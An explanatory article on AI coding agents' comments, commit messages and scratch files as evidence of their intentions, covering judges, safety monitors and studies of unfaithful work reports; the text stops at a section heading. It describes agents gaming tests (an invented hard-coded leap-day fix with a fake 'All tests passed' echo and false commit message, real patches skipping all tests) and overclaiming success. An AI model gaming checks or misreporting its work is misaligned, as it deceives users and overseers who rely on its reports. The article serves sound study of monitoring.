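# Code comments, commit messages and scratch files as visible intentions in agent transcripts

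## What does an agent write while it works, and who reads it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Coding agents edit files and run commands, while computer-use agents click and type in ordinary applications. Agents also write a lot of prose as they work, and some of it is part of their actions, such as code comments, commit messages (the short descriptions that programmers attach to each saved set of changes), to-do files, lines that a script prints, and explanations in a field of a tool call. This prose is the agent's visible writing, as distinct from its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that the model produces before or between actions and that developers often hide.

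Readers often mistake an agent's visible writing for its reasoning. A programmer may skim the commit message and skip the changed lines. A language model scoring the run may read a comment that explains some odd code and judge the code less harshly. To understand the run accurately, these readers need to distinguish what the agent did, what it wrote about what it did, and why it did it.

### The loop and the transcript

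The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools with their parameters, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model. If the model outputs a message for the user, the turn ends. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

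Each new query includes the history so far, so a comment the agent wrote at step 3 is still part of its input at step 40. When the history is about to exceed the context window (the most text a model can handle in one query), Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in. Files on disk aren't affected, which is one reason for an agent to keep a notes file.

A transcript, or trajectory, is the ordered record of a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the transcript. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

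A transcript has several channels, and they differ in who composes the text and where it goes:

- The thinking block holds the chain of thought.
- Messages to the user include remarks during the work and the final report at the end.
- Tool-call arguments are the text that the agent passes to a tool: a command, a search query, a description.
- File contents usually travel as tool-call arguments too, but they stay on disk after the run.
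- Tool results come back from the environment. They can still contain the agent's own words, because a command can print any sentence the agent puts in it.

Users rarely see the thinking block in full. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on many models. Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, and developers can choose to receive these updates as readable text. Codex handles reasoning similarly. In Bolin's example, the reasoning item consists of a brief summary and a block of encrypted text.

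An agent's reasoning is less separate from its other output than this machinery suggests. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that reasoning is ordinary text. The model learns in training to emit a marker that opens a reasoning channel, and a parser routes whatever follows into a separate stream. Where the reasoning ends up therefore depends on a learned habit. Ronacher reports that older models, with thinking switched off, sometimes reasoned inside the shell tool and sent the text to a system file that discards its input. He doesn't say how often this happened, but it shows that reasoning can appear in a tool-call argument. Developers sometimes ask for visible reasoning too. Anthropic recommends that people testing their tools instruct the test agents to write out their reasoning before each tool call.

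### An invented transcript

The following run is invented. A user asks a coding agent to repair a date parser, a function that turns text such as "2024-02-29" into a date. Eleven of its twelve tests pass. The twelfth, `test_leap_day`, fails because the parser allows February only 28 days. The agent adds these lines at the top of the function:

```python
# Hard-coded to get test_leap_day passing; other leap years still fail.
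if text == "2024-02-29":
    return date(2024, 2, 29)
```

The whole run looks like this:

| Step | Channel | Text (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking block | "February stops at 28. The test checks only one date, so returning that date directly will do." |
| 2 | Message to the user | "The failing test involves 29 February. Editing the parser now." |
| 3 | File contents, `dates.py` | The three lines above, with their comment |
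| 4 | File contents, `TODO.md` | "Fix leap years properly later" |
| 5 | Tool-call argument | `pytest -q; echo "All tests passed"` |
| 6 | Tool result | "12 passed", then "All tests passed" |
| 7 | Tool-call argument | `git commit -am "Fix leap-year parsing"` |
| 8 | Final report | "Leap-year dates now parse correctly and the test suite passes." |

In step 5, the semicolon makes the shell print "All tests passed" whether or not the tests pass. Only the "12 passed" line in the tool result comes from the test program; the agent wrote the other line. The commit command in step 7 includes only files that Git, the version-control program, already tracks, so it leaves out the new file `TODO.md`, and a colleague who reviews the commit won't see it.

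### Judges, rewards and monitors

A test script runs the code and checks the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from software projects, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Tests don't fully measure quality, so evaluators often add a judge, a language model that scores a run or its result. According to Anthropic, evaluations of coding agents typically use unit tests for correctness and a language-model rubric for overall code quality.

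Developers can also use scores of this kind to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks many times, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that behaviour from high-scoring attempts becomes more likely and behaviour from low-scoring attempts less likely. This can change how the agent words its comments as well as the code it writes.

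OpenAI's *Graders* documents a training and evaluation feature that the company is retiring, and it shows what a judge may be given. The developer writes a prompt for the judge and inserts pieces of the trained model's output, such as its text and tool calls. The list of available pieces has no separate entry for hidden reasoning. The judge returns a number, normally between 0 and 1. Other set-ups supply more material. For example, a trace-grading tool from OpenAI lets developers grade the record of an agent's run as well as its end product.

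Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The invented agent does this on a small scale, since its patch passes the test but leaves the parser broken. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a real training run in which an agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments, until staff noticed each one and patched the bugs behind it. A model grader can have exploitable flaws too. According to OpenAI, the symptom is that a model scores highly with the grader and poorly with human experts.

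A monitor, by contrast, is a model or classifier that reads a run to flag misconduct, and its flag may or may not affect the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought together with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions, which the developer can then block, replace or review more closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces, and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. The investigators examine tool actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the full sequence of activity.

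The next table shows who normally sees each channel. The judge's column is the least certain, because it depends on what each developer puts into the judge's prompt.

| Channel | User | Code reviewer | Test script | Judge that sets the reward | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking block | A summary or nothing | No | No | Not by design; accidents happen | Often |
| Messages during the run | Yes | No | No | Often | Yes |
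| Commands and other tool-call arguments | In the activity log, if the product shows one | No | No | Often | Yes |
| Code and its comments | Yes, in the files | Yes | Runs the code, skips the comments | Usually | Yes |
| Scratch files, such as `TODO.md` | If the user opens them | Only if the agent commits them | No | If it gets the run or the working folder | Yes |
| Commit message | Yes | Yes | No | Often | Yes |
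| Tool results | In the activity log, if the product shows one | No | Produces its own | Often | Yes |
| Final report | Yes | Sometimes | No | Usually | Yes |

### What a judge still sees without the thinking block

Some developers deliberately keep the chain of thought from the judge. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why the company does this. If training rewards the results of reasoning but not the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought, and a monitor can still look for them there. But developers do evaluate the agent's actions, usually with an AI, and reward them accordingly.

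Visible writing is on the rewarded side of that line. If step 1 is deleted from the invented transcript, a judge that reads the code still finds the comment where the agent admits that the fix is hard-coded. A judge that also gets the tool calls can read the to-do note and the commit message. Withholding the thinking block hides only one of the several places where the agent stated its intentions.

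In its 2025 work, OpenAI compared a monitor that saw only an agent's actions, such as code patches and shell commands, with one that also saw its chain of thought. One of the patches it published switches off every test in a project, with the message "Skipping all tests due to unimplemented BuildTool". Another deletes the main check in a test and leaves a comment that ends "Adjusting expectation". Anyone who receives the patches also receives these sentences. The second is more telling because it comes from an agent whose training had penalised suspicious thoughts. OpenAI judged that the agent's chain of thought gave no clear warning of the hack, but the agent described the change in plain English in the patch.

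The separation can also fail from the other direction. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. Pachocki describes a slower erosion that involves no mistake. Modern models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so the line between supervised and unsupervised text becomes less clear.

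### Plans, motives and reports

A reader with access to every channel still has to work out whether each line gives a plan (what the agent will do next), a motive (why), or a report (what it did or found). Codex has a tool for plans, which takes a required plan and an optional explanation.

Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a line is a plan or a report. "Fix leap years properly later" and "Fix leap-year parsing" both start with "Fix", but the first is a to-do note stating a plan, while the second is a commit message, which programmers conventionally read as a report. A single line can also contain both a report and a motive. In the `dates.py` comment, the agent reports that the date is hard-coded and that other leap years fail, and also gives its motive, getting the test to pass.

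The distinction matters because reports and plans need different checks. A reader can check a report against the files, the tool results and the outcome. In the invented example, the parser fails on "2020-02-29", so the commit message is wrong. The printed "All tests passed" is true, but it would have appeared even if a test had failed. To check a plan, the reader can look at what the agent does afterwards. The run ends with leap years still broken, so the agent didn't fulfill its plan, but that doesn't show that the plan was insincere when the agent wrote it.

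Motives are much harder to establish. The three added lines would look identical if the agent had taken the request to mean "make the test pass", if it had been short of time and meant to come back, or if training had taught it that passing tests is rewarded. The thinking block is perhaps better evidence than a comment, but the same model wrote it, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that reading the chain of thought is no panacea. The skipped tests in OpenAI's example raise the same difficulty. The code shows that the patch skips every test. The agent's stated reason is a missing component, but a simpler explanation could be that it was told to make all the unit tests pass and skipped them so they couldn't fail.

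## Why do agents put plans and motives into code, files and commit messages?

The agent that switched off every test could have left the message empty, but it gave a reason, and agents leave similar sentences throughout their work. There are four plausible causes. Writing may help the model work out its next step, as a chain of thought does. The text may store something the model will need once older text has dropped out of its context. It may be meant for a reader. Or the model may be copying programmers, whose comments and commit messages are part of its training data. One line can have several of these causes. Anyone who treats a comment as the agent's reasoning is assuming that the agent used it to work something out or to remember something.

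### When agents write, and for whom

Some tool calls have a field for an explanation. Codex's instructions, reproduced in the code change *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, told the model to give a one-sentence explanation in a `justification` field when a command needed wider permissions. According to OpenAI, Codex in its automatic mode asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need network access. The agent therefore writes the explanation before it acts, for a user who can refuse.

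Agents write code comments in the same edit as the code. Willison asked Claude Sonnet 4 for an assembly language program that draws a fractal in text characters. It didn't compile, so he started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it to run the build command. Claude Code kept reading the errors, changing the code and trying again, and it added more comments as it went. Neither of his prompts mentioned comments. The likely reader of these comments is whoever opens the file next, which may be the agent itself.

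An agent usually starts a to-do or plan file before it begins work and updates it along the way. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the examples of Claude Code's to-do list and a `NOTES.md` file that a developer's own agent might maintain. The agent writes both mainly for itself.

An agent writes a printed message before the command runs, but the message appears afterwards. In the date-parser run, the agent wrote "All tests passed" before it had run the tests. Usually the user or the agent reads the message in the output. The thoughts that Ronacher's older models put into the shell tool went to `/dev/null`, which discards them, but the words remain in the command. Agent loops such as Ark, the small research agent in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), feed a record of past tool calls back to the model. If that record keeps the full command,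 the model can still read thoughts that were discarded from the output.

Agents write commit messages after making an edit. Berkowitz describes agents that commit their changes with descriptive messages and update a progress log in *How Anthropic builds smarter long running AI agents inspired by human engineering*. Colleagues can read these messages, and so can the agent in its next session.

### Writing to work something out

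A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in everything that follows. The model could write that result in a comment or a tool-call argument instead of a thinking block.

Anthropic built the "think" tool to exploit this. The tool has one required argument, a string called `thought`, and according to the description the model sees, using it only appends the thought to the log. Willison (2025) writes in *The "think" tool*, "This tool does nothing at all." If scores rise when the tool is available, the writing itself is probably the reason.

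Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent has to follow company policy. On the retail tasks, the success rate in single attempts rose from 0.783 to 0.812 with the tool alone. On the harder airline tasks it rose from 0.370 to 0.570, but not all of that gain came from the tool, because the model also received a prompt with examples of how to think about customer requests. Without that prompt the gain was smaller, and about the same as from Claude's built-in thinking. Anthropic also tried a version on SWE-bench and measured an average improvement of 1.6%, comparing 30 samples with the tool to 144 without it. The effect looks real but mostly modest, and Anthropic now recommends built-in thinking over the tool in most cases.

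The most direct evidence about comments comes from *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. System prompts restricted how each model could reason: only in executable code, only in natural-language comments, in both, in an ordinary chain of thought, or not at all. A response counted as correct if its final answer matched exactly.

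With no limit on length, comments matched or beat the ordinary chain of thought in most configurations. Gemini, for example, scored 100% on GSM8K with comments and 89% with a chain of thought. On hard problems, the models needed to write something before answering. When they had to answer HMMT questions directly, GPT-5.1, Grok and DeepSeek fell to between 3% and 10%, though Gemini scored 50%.

Su and colleagues then capped each model at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens it had used in each condition. At 30%, Gemini's accuracy was 0% with comments and 43% with code. At 50%, it was 0% with comments and 47% with code. Su and colleagues suggest that half-finished code still conveys its intent, unlike half-finished prose. Gemini may instead have run out of tokens before it reached an answer, since a response with no final answer scores zero however good its reasoning was. The paper doesn't separate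 the two explanations.

The paper also doesn't give its sample sizes. Its appendix links the budget test to AIME, which sets 30 problems a year, and every percentage quoted for that test matches a whole number of problems out of 30. If the sample is 30, Gemini's 43% is 13 problems, which is still far from zero, but smaller differences are less reliable. Su and colleagues conclude that mixing code and comments does worse than using either alone. One of their examples is Grok at the 30% budget, which scored 80% with the mixture and 90% with either alone, a difference of only three problems if the sample is 30.

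So a model can reason in comments when it has nowhere else to do it, but that doesn't show that it does so in an ordinary coding run. Su and colleagues studied only mathematics, and they list coding as a domain still to be checked. A coding agent with thinking switched on may have already decided what to do before it writes its first comment.

When a model's usual place for reasoning is missing, the reasoning may turn up elsewhere. Ronacher's report about the shell tool is only an anecdote, but he adds that a custom think tool can draw reasoning out of some models only when their native reasoning is disabled. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), a paper on the hidden reasoning of commercial models, also treats tool arguments as a place where deliberation can appear. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that with thinking disabled, the model can "occasionally" put thinking tags into its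 visible reply, and that a system prompt forbidding thinking makes this more common. The guide gives no rate, and it describes leaks into visible replies rather than shell commands.

A rate would also depend heavily on what counts as reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which evaluates models with switchable thinking, defines "chain-of-thought leakage" into replies for its graders so that it includes phrases such as "let me check", even if a well-organised answer follows. An agent might write those words to keep a user informed, so a count based on this definition would mix leaked reasoning with messages meant for the user.

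Some developers train models to reason in tool calls. The training templates in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) include a system prompt that tells the model to use the Python tool for internal reasoning and that the user won't see the code. Another allows up to 20 code executions during the reasoning and tells the model to prefer running code to reasoning in words. A Python call from a model trained this way may be part of its reasoning even though it looks like an action.

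### Writing to remember

Memory is a stronger explanation, because developers build agents that depend on it. When the harness shortens or clears a long history, the model can no longer read the missing parts. Anthropic's guide on context engineering recommends that the agent regularly write notes outside the context window and read them back later.

Anthropic's example is Claude playing Pokémon. Over thousands of game steps, the agent tallied its progress towards each objective, drew maps of places it had explored, and noted which attacks worked against which opponents. Nobody had told it how to structure this memory. After a context reset, it read the notes and continued training sequences that lasted hours. Anthropic doesn't report a run without the notes for comparison, but they almost certainly made this possible, because they were the agent's main link to what it had been doing before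 the reset.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a set-up in which the first session creates a start-up script, a log called `claude-progress.txt`, and an initial commit. Each later session makes some progress on the project and leaves a structured update. Before writing any code, a new session looks through the directories, reads the progress file and the feature list, examines the Git history, and tests that the program still works, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*. Commit messages are therefore one of the few sources of information a new session has about earlier ones.

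Some systems go further and let the agent replace parts of its own record. The prompt in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tells the model to swap a large tool result for a summary, and to compress its thinking after a long stretch of reasoning. The agent then works from its summary, so if the summary leaves something out, the agent may have to look it up again or do without it.

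How much an agent needs notes depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models lost the thinking blocks of previous turns, while Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 and higher keep them. With the older models, a plan had to be written outside the thinking block, such as in a file, to still be available at the user's next request. Harness design also depends on the model. Anthropic introduced context resets for Sonnet 4.5 because it wrapped up its work too early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the assumptions behind such designs become outdated as models improve.

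### Writing for a reader

Agents also explain themselves because people want to follow the work. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5, the model tends to announce what it is about to do, and developers can get more or less of this narration by describing the updates they want. One suggested instruction is to write a single sentence before the first tool call, then give updates only when the agent finds something important or changes direction. If one line in the prompt can remove most of the narration, the agent probably doesn't need it to do the task.

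In a sample update from Anthropic, the agent reports that a retry never renews an expired login credential, then names the file it is about to fix. The update combines a report with a plan and reads like a thought, and software may even label it as one. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a setting for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that turns off thinking at the start of a turn. With this setting, the short progress notes between tool calls come back labelled as reasoning, so a reader who relies on the label would mistake a message to the user for the model's reasoning.

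Developers sometimes ask for motives outright. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a thinking prompt that limits the model to the "why" and "what" of its next step, in one paragraph of fewer than 100 words. Any motive the model gives there is partly a response to the prompt. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with Opus 5, which may refuse a prompt or tool description that asks it to write out its reasoning verbatim. The company suggests asking instead for a short explanation of the answer or a summary of the actions taken. This is somewhat at odds with its advice that people testing tools should have agents write their reasoning before each call. It also means that more of the prose developers can read is explanation written for them.

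### Writing out of habit

Models may write comments because they were trained to continue public code, which is full of them. This is plausible and would explain the comments Willison got without asking, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain the behaviour of automatic controllers, the prompt told the coding model not to add comments or other extraneous content. The model occasionally added them anyway, so the developers wrote a function to remove everything that wasn't code. The model may have had a habit of commenting strong enough to override the instruction at times, or it may simply have been careless with instructions. A proper test would train the same model with and without comments in its data.

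Agents can also pick up human practices from the prompt. Anthropic says the daily practices of good software engineers inspired the progress file and the use of Git history in its agent harness. An agent that writes careful commit messages in that harness is following instructions, whatever it learned in training.

Training data can also teach an agent to give reasons that played no part in any decision. *JET* (2026) trains agents that answer questions about a code repository, partly to make them stop searching once they have enough evidence. To make training examples, it gives a second model the conversation up to the stopping point, the final answer, and three samples of the agent's writing. The second model, which already knows where the conversation ends, then writes the agent's last message before the answer "in the agent's own voice", stating what the agent has established and that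 this is enough. An agent trained on these messages learns to state a reason for stopping at the right moment. It may also learn to use that reason when deciding to stop, but we can't tell from the training text whether it does.

### The deletion test

The four causes are hard to tell apart by reading, but an experiment can at least show whether the agent uses a line. The experimenter stops the run just after the agent writes the line, deletes or alters it, leaves everything else unchanged, and lets the agent continue. Because model outputs are partly random, this takes many restarts from both versions. The test compares P(*a* | *h*) with P(*a* | *h′*), the probabilities of each later action *a* given the original record *h* and the altered record *h′*. If the probabilities differ, the line works as reasoning; otherwise, it is commentary.

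Changing a note from "returning that date directly will do" to "the leap-year rule needs fixing" tests whether its content matters. Deleting the note also shortens the record, which might have its own effect, so a careful experimenter would also try replacing the note with neutral text of the same length. The experiments in *Broken Chains* come close to a deletion test, but they prevent or cut short the writing and measure only the final answer. There is also suggestive evidence in Anthropic's guide to Opus 5, which says that with thinking disabled, the model sometimes writes a tool call as plain text. The call never runs, but the text stays in the history and affects later turns.

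The date-parser transcript is invented, so nobody can run the test on it. But the likely results are easy to reason through, assuming the thinking block stays in the record.

| Step | Line | Change | Likely effect on the rest of the run | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking: return the date directly | Alter it to "fix the leap-year rule" | The agent writes a different patch | Reasoning |
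| 2 | Message: "Editing the parser now" | Delete | None, since step 1 already has the diagnosis and the plan | Commentary |
| 3 | Comment: "other leap years still fail" | Delete | The code stays the same, but the agent may not write the to-do note | Commentary on the code, perhaps reasoning for step 4 |
| 4 | `TODO.md`: "Fix leap years properly later" | Delete | None, since the agent never acts on it | Commentary |
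| 5 | `echo "All tests passed"` | Delete | None, since "12 passed" still appears | Commentary |
| 6 | Printed "All tests passed" | Delete | None, for the same reason | Commentary |
| 7 | Commit message: "Fix leap-year parsing" | Replace with "Update dates.py" | At most, different wording in the final report | Commentary |
| 8 | Final report | Delete | None, since nothing follows | Commentary |

The "12 passed" in step 6 would easily meet the test, because the agent would probably go back to work if it read "1 failed" instead. But the test program wrote those words, so they are evidence the agent used, not part of its visible writing.

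The agent wrote the comment in step 3 just above the code, in the same tool call, so the comment could have shaped the lines beneath it. To test this, an experimenter would have to stop the model mid-edit, right after the comment. A line can fail the test merely because another line holds the same information. With step 1 in the record, the comment probably adds little, because the decision is already there. With thinking switched off, the comment might be the first place where the agent settles on hard-coding the date, and deleting it could change the code. The message in step 2 could also matter more in that case.

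The results also change if a second session picks up the project from a fresh copy of the repository. The commit left out `TODO.md`, so the new agent doesn't see the reminder. It reads the false message "Fix leap-year parsing" in the Git history and uses it in its own reasoning, so it has little cause to look at leap years again unless it opens `dates.py` and sees the comment. If the message had been "Hard-code one leap day to pass the test", the new agent might well have repaired the parser.

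## Is what an agent writes about its own work accurate?

A false commit message misled the agent that continued work on the date parser in a second session. Researchers have measured how often real agents' reports are wrong and, on a smaller scale, how often agents depart from their stated plans. There is less evidence about motives, and it comes from individual cases.

### Descriptions of pull requests

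A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project, with a description for the people who decide whether to accept it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 closed pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular public projects. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the code:

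*s* = 0.3 × *scope* + 0.4 × *files* + 0.3 × *task*

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The files term checks whether the pull request changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, and the task term checks whether the description's wording suits the type of task. Gong and colleagues counted the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 as serious mismatches.

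The true rate of mismatches is probably higher, because the score misses many of them. Two of the researchers tested it by labelling 600 pull requests by hand. Its precision was 0.742 (the share of flagged cases that were real mismatches) and its recall was 0.548 (the share of real mismatches it flagged). Those rates would fit a sample with 42 clear mismatches, in which the score flagged 31 pull requests and was right about 23. The score also can't detect a plausible falsehood. "Fix leap-year parsing" would probably pass as a short description of a small bug fix to the parser, even if it were false.

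The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions into eight types. The most common type, at 45.4%, claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or placeholder text. These percentages are shares of the mismatched descriptions, not of all descriptions.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the rest. Among those accepted, the mismatched ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, against 16.0 for the others. But the agents differ greatly:

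| Agent | Pull requests | Serious mismatches | Accepted, no serious mismatch | Accepted, serious mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 59.4% | 3.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 87.2% | 62.5% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 58.3% | 45.5% |

Copilot accounts for 234 of the mismatches, more than half, and reviewers accepted only eight of them. Without Copilot, the acceptance rate is about 62% for mismatches and 82% for the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Mismatches were still associated with lower acceptance in a regression that controlled for agent, task type and change size.

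This doesn't show that reviewers rejected the work because of its description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the mismatched pull requests may have been abandoned drafts, which nobody would have accepted however they were described.

### Single commits and whole changes

People also write poor descriptions, so agents need to be compared with them. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests. The agent sample came from the same public collection that Gong and colleagues used. Agents described single commits better than humans did, but were slightly worse at describing the whole pull request.

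For single commits, the researchers had a small language model write a message from the code change alone, then used vectors to measure how similar it was to the real message. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for humans. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the agents' messages higher, with a median of 4 out of 10 against 2 for humans. For whole pull requests, the researchers compared each pull request's description with its commit messages. The median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for humans, a smaller effect than for single commits.

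Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe each step precisely but struggle to summarize several commits together. This is plausible, since a commit message covers one recent edit, while a pull request description has to cover every change. However, the median agent pull request had one commit, against two for humans, so many agent pull requests had no separate commits to combine.

Neither measure is a good test of truth. The comparison for whole pull requests doesn't use the code, so a description that repeats a false commit message scores well. The comparison for single commits does start from the code, but it gives higher scores to messages that resemble what another model would write, which may favour agents. It also gives higher scores to messages on the right subject, so "Fix leap-year parsing" could score well even if the commit doesn't fix the parsing.

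### Reports from real coding sessions

A stricter method is to check each claim in a report against the record of the session. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* for 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. They called a claim unfaithful to what the agent did or observed if the record contradicted it or if it asserted more than the record established. The absence of a test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

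Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Other errors were smaller. For example, one agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that the total had risen to 14. Because all of these claims came from user complaints, the collection probably over-represents errors that are easy to notice.

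In August 2026, researchers scored 8,600 real sessions, drawn from SWE-chat and their own use of coding agents, and found a much lower rate, with severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions. An agent oversells when its words would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture, even though its own tool results or reasoning contained the accurate one. They counted a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live under a false assurance.

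The researchers used a language-model judge, Claude Opus 5, and built its instructions in several rounds:

1. They gave another model a plain description of overselling and some annotated transcripts. It drafted a rubric, which they corrected by hand.
2. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves.
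3. They had a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case that each severe finding was wrong and then decide whether to overturn it. They reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again.

Most of this checking removed false alarms among the severe cases, so the judge is more likely to have missed real cases than to have flagged false ones. The researchers themselves found it hard to notice when an agent left something out, because doing so requires checking the entire transcript.

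The 37% and 1.8% figures are compatible because the first counts reports with any unsupported claim, including a wrong file count, while the second counts sessions with a flagrant or damaging one. A developer who checks every sentence in a report should expect frequent errors. Outright fabrication is much rarer, but a team that runs thousands of sessions will still encounter it.

Neither figure can be used to rank the models. People in the 8,600 sessions chose which model to use for each job, so each model had a different mix of tasks and users. A model that developers use for deployments has more chances to oversell its work severely than one they use for small edits, even if both are equally honest. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks.

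Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models the same tasks, which were to review sets of files in five scenarios and report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had appeared in a tool result. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

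An agent that misses files can still report the gap honestly. The agent did so in 19.6% of incomplete runs, explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8%, and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The files contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their users.

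These rates are too high to apply to ordinary coding. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thorough review demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The experiment still shows that models from several developers overclaim without any instruction or pressure to deceive.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine of the final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. In one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own record showed one of them at 36 and 22. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. That sample is small enough that a true error rate of about one in eight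 could still have produced no conflicts by chance. But the pattern makes sense, since an agent has little obvious reason to invent a failure. The date-parser run also fits the pattern, with a true comment admitting that other leap years still fail and a false commit message claiming a fix.

### Plans and the next action

For plans, the question is whether the agent goes on to do what it wrote. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 runs by three agents that repair code: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They divided each run into steps, each with a thought (the agent's written reasoning), an action and a result, and labelled by hand how these related to one another. A thought and an action matched if, for example, the agent wrote that it needed to see where a function was used and then searched for that function.

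Mismatches were rare, making up 1.4% of thought-action pairs for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover. They were more common in runs that failed. For OpenHands, the rate was 3.5% in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones. At least one mismatch occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and in one of its 10 successful runs. Part of that last difference arises because RepairAgent's failed runs were longer, averaging 40 steps compared with 22 for successful ones.

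In one mismatch, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix for a bug called Compress_13 and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. According to Bouzenia and Pradel, the correct patch was available at step 6, and the confusion kept the agent working until step 38. The empty submission looks like a slip, because the agent gained nothing from it.

So these agents' stated next step usually matched their next action. RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, which is very old by now, and the rates for current models may differ. The study compared each thought only with the action in the same step, because more distant relationships are hard to label, so it can't show how often agents keep a promise such as "Fix leap years properly later". A match also doesn't show that the thought produced the action. Showing that would require a deletion test.

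### Motives and the `No_macro_used` case

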